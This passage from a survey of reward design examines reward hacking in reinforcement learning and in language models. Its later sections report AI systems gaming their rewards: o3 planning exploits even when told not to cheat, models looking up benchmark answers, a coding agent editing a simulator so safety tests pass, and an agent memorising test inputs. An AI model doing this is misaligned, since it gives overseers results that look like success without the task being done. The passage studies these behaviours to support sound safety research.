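Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure with 11 practitioners, again using Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs and chose which of two rewards fitted it better. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when they also saw a chart comparing the rankings. Using the coefficient also seemed quicker, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison didn't count the time someone would need to rank the runs.

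Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore asked another 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. All 11 saw the returns of 15 pairs of runs and which run in each pair an expert preferred. Six also saw the coefficient after each change to the weights.

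Agents trained with the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. Both averages are very uncertain because there were so few participants (the standard errors are 18 and 20 points). The work was also still slow, with participants changing the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

A high coefficient can be misleading if the ranking leaves out important runs. With a bonus of 1 for square 2 and γ = 0.99, the robot's straight walk to the goal returns 10.7 and its clumsy seven-move route returns 10.4, so the two are ranked correctly. A designer who ranked only those runs would get a perfect coefficient and miss the loop, which returns about 50. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including runs that behave very differently, for example runs from partly trained agents with different rewards.

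### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. The best-known method is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2024. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes its steps.

1. A language model receives a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code, but not any reward that comes with it.
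2. It writes several candidate rewards as short programs.
3. PPO trains a policy with each candidate.
4. Eureka keeps the candidate whose policy scores best on the task.
5. The language model receives a report on how each part of that reward changed during training, revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

In one round on a task where a robot arm had to press a button, the language model wrote eight reward functions. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. The reward functions were ordinary shaped rewards that added up terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centred.

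Many variants of Eureka followed, each with its own tests, which made them hard to compare. The 2026 paper introduces BIRD, a common test bed that includes 14 published methods, and compares six of them with equal amounts of training. The simulated robot tasks ranged from moving objects to caring for a patient. REvolve did best on most groups of tasks, but the others were hard to tell apart. Later rounds of revision brought less and less improvement, probably because the language models mostly adjusted the weights of existing reward terms.

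The researchers then switched on 30 individual design choices one at a time, including many of their own ideas. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy from the moment in training when its reward was highest
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model four rounds of history

The researchers tried 24 combinations of a few simple choices on four tasks and arrived at a recipe that ranked second overall across all 21 tasks. A variant that used the benchmark's own score to select rewards ranked first.

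These rankings use the reward that comes with each environment, called the reference reward, or a similar benchmark score. To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors watched recordings and rated whether the robot did the task and whether it did so naturally. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Policies for walking and crawling made the humanoid flail wildly.

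The reference reward itself was at fault. To test whether the explanation could instead be that reinforcement learning tends to find strange solutions, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies.

More worryingly, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on the environment's separate reward based on human preferences.

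The study is too small to measure how common such behaviour is, since it had two raters, who were also authors. They agreed well on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on whether its movements were natural (0.54). However, some failures are easy to recognise, such as a robot hopping backwards instead of walking properly.

Raters' judgments of task completion from recordings matched the benchmark scores fairly well when a robot arm moved objects (0.78), but only weakly for the patient care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26). It is hard to tell from video how hard a robot is pressing or exactly how fast it is moving. The researchers expect vision models, which some methods already use to choose between rewards, to have the same difficulty. They recommend giving these models the measurements that decide success, such as the robot's speed.

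## Why a higher score can mean a worse result

The flailing humanoids earned high scores for unwanted behaviour. To study such cases mathematically, researchers compare the proxy reward with a true reward, one that would capture the intended goal exactly. Designers can rarely write down the true reward, but they can still study what happens when the proxy differs from it.

### When a proxy is hackable

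Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If J is the expected return, this means there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom.

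| Rooms cleaned | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | 3 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 1 | 4 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 5 |

Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy return from 0 to 2 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2, so the proxy is hackable. If the robot has time for only two rooms, maximising the proxy gives a true return of 2, although 4 is possible.

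If each room is truly worth 1, the same proxy is unhackable. Raising the proxy return requires cleaning at least one more of the two counted rooms. That adds at least 1 to the true return, and neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true return cannot fall.

### What the theorem proves

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. If the robot instead tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else, its proxy and true returns both average 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

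Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general, covering any environment with finitely many states and actions and any Markov rewards. Their theorem assumes that the set of possible policies contains an open set, meaning at least one policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies in the set identically.

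A return is a sum of rewards weighted by discounted visit counts, such as the 5.26 for the kitchen and 4.74 for the hall. Each policy can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are these counts. The return under any given reward then rises at a constant rate in one fixed direction. If the returns under two rewards rise in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. In an open set of policies, a small enough step of this kind always leads to another policy in the set.

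The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies whose proxy return is within some margin of the best, so ignoring policies with low proxy return doesn't avoid the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to the set of deterministic policies, which is finite. On any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same return. The policies that a small neural network can represent fall between these cases, because they form an infinite set but only a thin slice of all possible policies. Some sets of this kind allow a useful unhackable proxy and others do not.

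The theorem proves that a bad switch between two policies exists, but training may never make that switch. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

The definition also counts harmless cases. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change instead of washing dishes would have a low proxy return and a very high true return, so switching to washing dishes would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. This makes almost any dishwashing reward hackable, although a robot is unlikely to find the climate policy and then make that switch. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a later definition could ignore small losses of true return, or weight each harmful switch by how likely training is to make it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the original definition too restrictive and starts instead from proxies that correlate with the true reward.

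### Goodhart's law and the bend in the path

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often summed up as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results are a fair guide to what students know until the stakes are high enough that students cheat. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that training on an imperfect proxy for the true return will first raise that return and later lower it.

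*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this rise and fall with the same map of policies. Suppose the cleaning robot divides its time between the attic, the kitchen and standing idle. The true reward is 1 for an hour in the attic and 3 for an hour in the kitchen, but the proxy reward is 2 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen. Idling earns nothing under either. The robot starts with equal shares and always shifts its time in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

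| Stage | Attic | Kitchen | Idle | Proxy reward per hour | True reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| No idle time left | 67% | 33% | 0% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first the robot replaces idling with work in the attic, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy only by taking time from the kitchen. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward falls below its starting level.

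The possible ways of dividing the robot's time form a triangle on the map. The robot first crosses the triangle in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. This is 71° from the direction that raises the true reward fastest, and because the angle is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the robot reaches the edge of the triangle, it has to turn 60° and follow the edge. It is then moving 131° from the true reward's direction, which is more than 90°, so the true reward falls.

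In larger environments, the triangle becomes a many-sided shape, and the path bends each time it meets a new side. Karwowski and colleagues showed that each bend turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward is more likely to fall late in training. A fall is less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is smaller.

Their stopping rule requires the designer to know only that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction cannot lower the true reward if φ + θ is at most 90°. The designer can check this without knowing the true reward by calculating the slope, which is the gain in proxy return divided by the distance moved on the map. Training should stop when the slope falls below sin θ times the steepest possible slope.

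For the cleaning robot, the threshold is sin 71°, or 95% of the steepest slope. The slope is 100% of the steepest while the robot gives up idling and 50% while it gives up the kitchen, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak. If the designer knew that the two directions were within 30° of each other, the threshold would be 50% and the robot could safely continue.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They generated true rewards at random and mixed them with other random rewards to make proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Real designers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice.

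The stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. This loss is often larger than the fall would have been, because the rule guards against every true reward function that the angle θ allows. The rule also fails if the designer underestimates θ. A model-free agent must also estimate its visit counts from many runs, which is slow and noisy.

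### More capable agents, worse results

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already tested in realistic simulations whether more capable agents do worse on the true reward. Their four environments were road traffic with some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, with three kinds of fault.

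| Fault | Meaning | Example from traffic | Proxies for which larger networks lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right concerns with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different measure of the same concept | Average speed instead of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | Measurement in too small an area | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 |

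They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's networks, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

One such switch occurred where cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward penalised long commutes, and the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the self-driving car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Because the highway had more cars than the ramp, stopping the car raised the average speed, but the car never finished its commute.

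Besides model size, training time and precision of control also mattered. In a version of Riverraid that penalised jerky movement too little, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a separate driving task, finer control of the cars left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

Whether some of these results count as failures depends on the choice of true reward. Larger networks gave the diabetic patient more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's expected cost, though many patients would prefer the safer treatment. They priced insulin at $0.32 per unit and an emergency visit at $1,350.

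Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have revealed most of these problems. The two were positively correlated in nearly all the environments tested, even for fully trained agents that were hacking. Average speed at the highway ramp was the only exception.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking without the true reward. They took a small network that behaved acceptably and measured how differently other policies acted in the same situations. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%.

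| Task | Average difference | Range of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Highway ramp, misweighting | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway ramp, scope | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Highway ramp, ontological | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Highway bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, ontological | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither version worked on every task, nor did a third that used another measure of distance. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and one of the researchers labelled them. Because the method measures how unusual a policy is, an agent that found a much better solution would also look unusual.

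### Later tests of capability

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that reward hacking gets worse as language models become more capable. A reward compresses many human concerns into one number, so a valid proof and a convincing fabrication may get the same score, and stronger optimisation finds whichever is easier to produce. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that compression alone does not make hacking inevitable, since a single number can still rank the outcomes of a particular task correctly.

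The experimental results are mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with scores on held-out tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. The more capable models had a smaller gap between the two scores, but even the best had some gap.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable. But on ambiguous problems, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate. The paper could not rule out that better models hack just as often but only on harder problems.

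*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some support to that possibility. It tested five models on three puzzles, each with planted loopholes and five levels of difficulty. At higher levels, for example, Wordle allowed fewer guesses and Tower of Hanoi had more disks. Most models used the loopholes more often as the puzzles got harder.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a sudden shift like those in Pan and colleagues' study. In its test environment, hacking appeared only in models above a certain size, which also showed measurable signs of reasoning about how to exploit their evaluator.

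These findings conflict less than they seem to. Stopping the car on the ramp earned more proxy reward than any policy that did the task as intended, so a better agent was more likely to find it. In the coding benchmarks, a correct program passes the visible tests as well as a rigged one does, so a more capable model can get full marks without a loophole until the task becomes too hard for it. These benchmarks also tested finished models, some of which their developers may have trained not to hack, while Pan and colleagues trained each agent directly on the faulty proxy.

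### Faulty rewards and faulty environments

An agent can also find a loophole when the reward is correct. Dharna and colleagues separate failures caused by the reward from failures caused by the environment. One of their cases is a hide-and-seek game that Bowen Baker and colleagues set up in a physics simulator in 2020. The hiders earned reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, so the reward matched the aim of the game.

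At first the playing area had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers fenced the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents then learned to build forts and climb ramps, as the researchers had hoped, but they also found errors in the simulated physics. Agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the game.

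The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier, had faults of both kinds. In one version, the reward was faulty because agents earned it for damaging the enemy. Some enemies had shields that recovered, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing off the enemies.

In an earlier version without such intermediate rewards, the agents' results improved steadily, and the researchers assumed the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalled watching the battles and seeing that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI, a competent player, then took over and won. The reward for winning was right, but the environment let the built-in AI earn it instead of the trained agents. The researchers fixed the boundary so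 that the built-in AI no longer took over.

Comparing the proxy with the true reward would not reveal a fault like box surfing, because both rewards are high when a seeker surfs to the shelter and finds the hiders. The fault is in the simulator, which allows a move the researchers did not intend. A robot that learned to rely on that move would fail in a real room.

The boundary between the two kinds of fault is blurry. Dharna and colleagues note that if the StarCraft researchers had penalised the agents whenever the built-in AI took over, the same behaviour would count as a fault in the reward. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the sensors or memory that supply its reward. In principle, a designer could write a reward that penalises every kind of tampering, provided that the state records its effects, but the designer would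 have to think of each trick first. Watching the agent therefore matters as much as checking the reward.

### The argument that a fixed goal leads to catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking did little harm, and designers could fix them once they noticed. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the same mistakes would be disastrous with a sufficiently capable agent. Their argument concerns rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

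One definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The first is the result of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the world or of anyone's wishes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a very capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want. Such an agent might rearrange the world beyond recognition. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold somewhere between the two.

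One example is a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages few and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a major blackout.

A simple case shows why Marklund and colleagues think such failures are hard to avoid.

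1. Only one possible outcome in a million is safe.
2. The outcomes fall into a million groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one of the groups. The designer doesn't know which.
3. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group.
4. To be safe at least half the time, the proxy must therefore put a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. This takes at least 9 bits of information about the designer's preferences per group.
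5. The whole proxy then needs at least 9 million bits.

Their general theorem has the same form. The proxy must contain at least the amount of information needed to pick out safe outcomes, divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

Nine million bits is only about a megabyte, so the conclusion depends heavily on that chance. If it were one in a trillion, the proxy would need about a terabyte. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. All of these figures are illustrative.

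The theorem also rests on several assumptions that may fail.

- **Knowing that one outcome is good says nothing about any other.** People's preferences are not like this, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays huge if all the outcomes in a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. If the groups were broad enough for an agent to reach some member of each in almost any situation, the requirement would be small.
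- **What is reachable is unrelated to what is good.** People have already shaped the world to suit themselves, so outcomes close to the present are often better than random ones. An agent with moderate abilities can mostly reach only those.
- **The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.** An agent that kept asking people about unfamiliar outcomes would need less information in advance.
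- **The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy.** Current systems do not, and most of them stop learning before people use them. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system would behave as if it were maximising a goal.

A proxy built on a language model also draws on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people want. That information counts towards the requirement, but nobody knows how much of it ends up in the reward.

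*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, makes the reference points more concrete. The upper one is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent, and the lower one is the value of a future unrelated to human preferences. In an example on a 48 × 48 grid, these are worth 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of that value. A robot that breaks a vase falls only slightly below the upper value. The lower value is still far better than what a malicious agent would produce. In the building game Minecraft, a future at the lower value might have random blocks where a city once stood, while a malicious agent would build the city its owner most hated.

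Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the uninformed policy, as long as the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in the real environment. This matches the cleaning robot, which did best when it stopped partway. The law guarantees that a good stopping point exists, but not that the designer can find it. A designer who sees only the proxy reward will see it keep rising past that point.

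## When tests, people or learned models give the reward

The proxies described so far were mostly formulas, such as average speed or a bonus for entering a square. Graceful movement and helpful answers are hard to define with a formula, although most people can recognise them. A designer can instead take the reward from a person's judgement, a model trained to predict such judgements, or an automatic check of the result. These rewards are still proxies, and an agent can earn them through unintended behaviour that the person, model or check fails to catch.

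### People as judges

The most direct method is for a person to score each piece of the agent's behaviour, but this takes too much time because agents often need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) required much less human effort. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. People compared clips more consistently than they scored them, and each comparison took three to five seconds.

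A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons between pairs of short clips of its behavior, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot gathered about 70 hours of experience in that time. Comparing all of it in pairs of two-second clips would have taken 63,000 comparisons, or about 70 hours at four seconds each. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but the backflips it produced were less elegant.

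But people can only reward what they can see. In another task, a simulated claw had to grasp an object while people judged it through a camera. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be grasping it. The agent could learn this without knowing that anyone was watching. Some of its movements probably happened to line the claw up with the object in the camera's view, people preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common.

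The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. That worked because the missing information was easy to identify and show. Someone judging a long report or a large program may not know what they are missing.

### Reward models trained on comparisons

A few hundred comparisons can guide 70 hours of practice because the agent's reward comes from a reward model, not directly from the person. The reward model is a neural network that learns to predict which clip the person would prefer. Three processes run at the same time.

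1. The agent acts, and an ordinary method such as a policy gradient trains it to maximise the reward model's scores.
2. People compare pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number and adds them up. Suppose the totals for two clips are 3 and 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the person's choice. If the person chose the first clip, this error is 0.13 and the reward model hardly changes. If they chose the second, the error is 2.13, and training lowers the first total and raises the second.

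With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. On seven Atari games, the results with 5,500 comparisons were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, training on human judgements worked better than training a similar algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car and so unintentionally shaped the reward.

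A reward model can also fail when the judgements it learns from are correct. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and based them on the game's true score so that they contained no mistakes. On the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies. The agent's behaviour had changed as it learned, and the reward model had to assign rewards to situations unlike those it had trained on.

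The remedy for the Pong failure is to keep collecting comparisons as the agent improves. But more comparisons of the claw from the same camera would only have trained the reward model to favour the trick more reliably.

### What happens when an agent optimises a reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can trust a reward model for language. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large one scored the language model's answers.

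The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n means more optimisation. To put this on a common scale, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from the original model's. For the best of n answers it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Its square root is the distance d, and the true quality R follows a simple curve:

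R(d) = d(α − βd)

The original model has a quality of 0, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5. It falls back to 0 at a distance of 10, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the original model's average answer. The reward model's score rises throughout.

| Answers to choose from | Distance | True quality with α = 1 and β = 0.1 |
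|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |

With these coefficients, nobody would draw enough samples to reach the peak. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in experiments with up to 60,000 answers, so some of their reward models must have had a larger β relative to α. They had chosen the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

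Simple random errors in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose its score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better in true quality, and the other point is noise. Choosing a higher score therefore never makes the answer worse on average. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or the reward model was wrong in some other way. It may, for example, misjudge unusual answers, which become more common with stronger optimisation.

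Reinforcement learning with PPO also made true quality rise and then fall, along a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d). PPO moved the language model much further than the other method did for the same gain, so distances are not comparable between the two. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in GRPO, had the same effect on true quality as stopping early.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the reward model overestimated its reward by about the same amount. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, larger agents often did worse on the true reward.

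*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall when a language model trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues never found a formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, the quantity a developer can most easily buy more of.

### The scorer that favoured goblins

In a commercial language model, a fault in the scorer may be too small for anyone to notice at first. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 and kept rising with later models. An investigation found that the word was concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". These made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of the uses of the word, so on average they used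 it about 78 times as often as other answers.

OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. To find the cause, it compared answers that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same problems that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers with either word tended to get a higher score from this reward. A goblin metaphor is a plausible sign of playfulness, so no single score would have looked wrong.

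The habit spread beyond the personality. As mentions rose in training with the "Nerdy" instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also reused some of its models' answers as examples for later fine-tuning, which probably reinforced the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, stopped using the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding assistant to suppress these mentions.

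### Automatic checks

A verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program, gives a reward of 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. It is easy to run and consistent, and a persuasive style doesn't affect it, which is why DeepSeek relied mainly on verifiers to train R1's reasoning. But tests cover only some of the cases that matter. Suppose a program should add any two numbers, and the tests try 2 + 3 and 10 + 4. A program that returns 5 for the first pair, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else gets the full reward.

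An agent that can run commands can also pass without doing the task, by finding and copying the expected answer or by changing the check itself. The US standards agency NIST reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. When Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

The gap between passing tests and doing the task tends to widen as the task grows. *SpecBench* has 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For a database, for example, the visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine several features in one query. The gap between the two pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000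 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, partly because some large programs are easy to divide into separate parts.

### Instructions not to cheat

By 2025, outside testers were finding reward hacking in finished models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mostly of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On one broad set of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs. On a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, and on one of those tasks it eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the whole scoring program.

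A model receives no reward during such a test. METR treats the cheating as evidence of a habit that the model learned in training, where similar behaviour earned reward.

o3 could recognize that its solutions weren't what the user wanted, whereas the CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR then added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

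| Instruction added | Runs in which o3 planned to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, a rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance could explain most of these differences. None of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR thought o3 could probably tell the Alzheimer's scenario was contrived, and it might act differently if it believed the stakes were real. People who did METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

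Instructions worked much better in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). It changed the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written descriptions, and told models to follow the descriptions, so a model could pass only by cheating. With loose instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 92% of one set of these problems. With the strictest instructions, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, it passed 1%. The rate for o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%.

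On larger problems that involved several files, a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model hand a faulty task back to a person lowered the rate further, to 9%. METR's instructions ruled out cheating but offered no other acceptable way to finish, which may be one reason they had so little effect.

### Whether more capable models cheat more

Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 produced different results on this question. The third, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks.

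| Benchmark | What an honest model does | What counts as hacking | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Fails the tests | Any pass | Generally more cheating, but newer Claude models cheat less than an older one |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Completes every step | Shortcuts recorded in the logs | No simple trend; training matters more |
| SpecBench | Passes both sets of tests | A gap between visible and hidden tests | Smaller gaps |

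Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the benchmarks measure. ImpossibleBench partly measures skill at cheating, because a weak model that tries to get around the tests and fails gets the same perfect score as an honest one.

SpecBench has the opposite bias. A weak model may write each feature of a database without taking a deliberate shortcut and still fail to make the features work together. It then passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, which the benchmark counts as reward hacking.

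Thaman's tasks always have an honest solution, and a program searches the log of each run for signs of a shortcut, so the result depends less on the model's skill. The shortcut rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, the conventionally fine-tuned model with the same base, scored 0.6%. Each model did 180 tasks, counting every link in a chain of tasks separately, so the two DeepSeek rates correspond to 25 tasks and 1 task. That difference is too large to be chance, but reinforcement learning was not the only difference in the two models' training.

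Models that almost never hacked on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which fits the earlier finding that agents turn to loopholes when honest work becomes difficult. The kind of task can matter even more than the model. In ImpossibleBench, researchers altered a single expected answer in each problem, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the multi-file problems but only 2.9% of the short ones. A developer therefore can't use a model's cheating rate on one benchmark to infer its rate on the developer's own tasks.

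### Rates in 2026

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models in eight settings, some unrelated to programming. All the leading models exploited faulty specifications, and Grok 4 did so most often.

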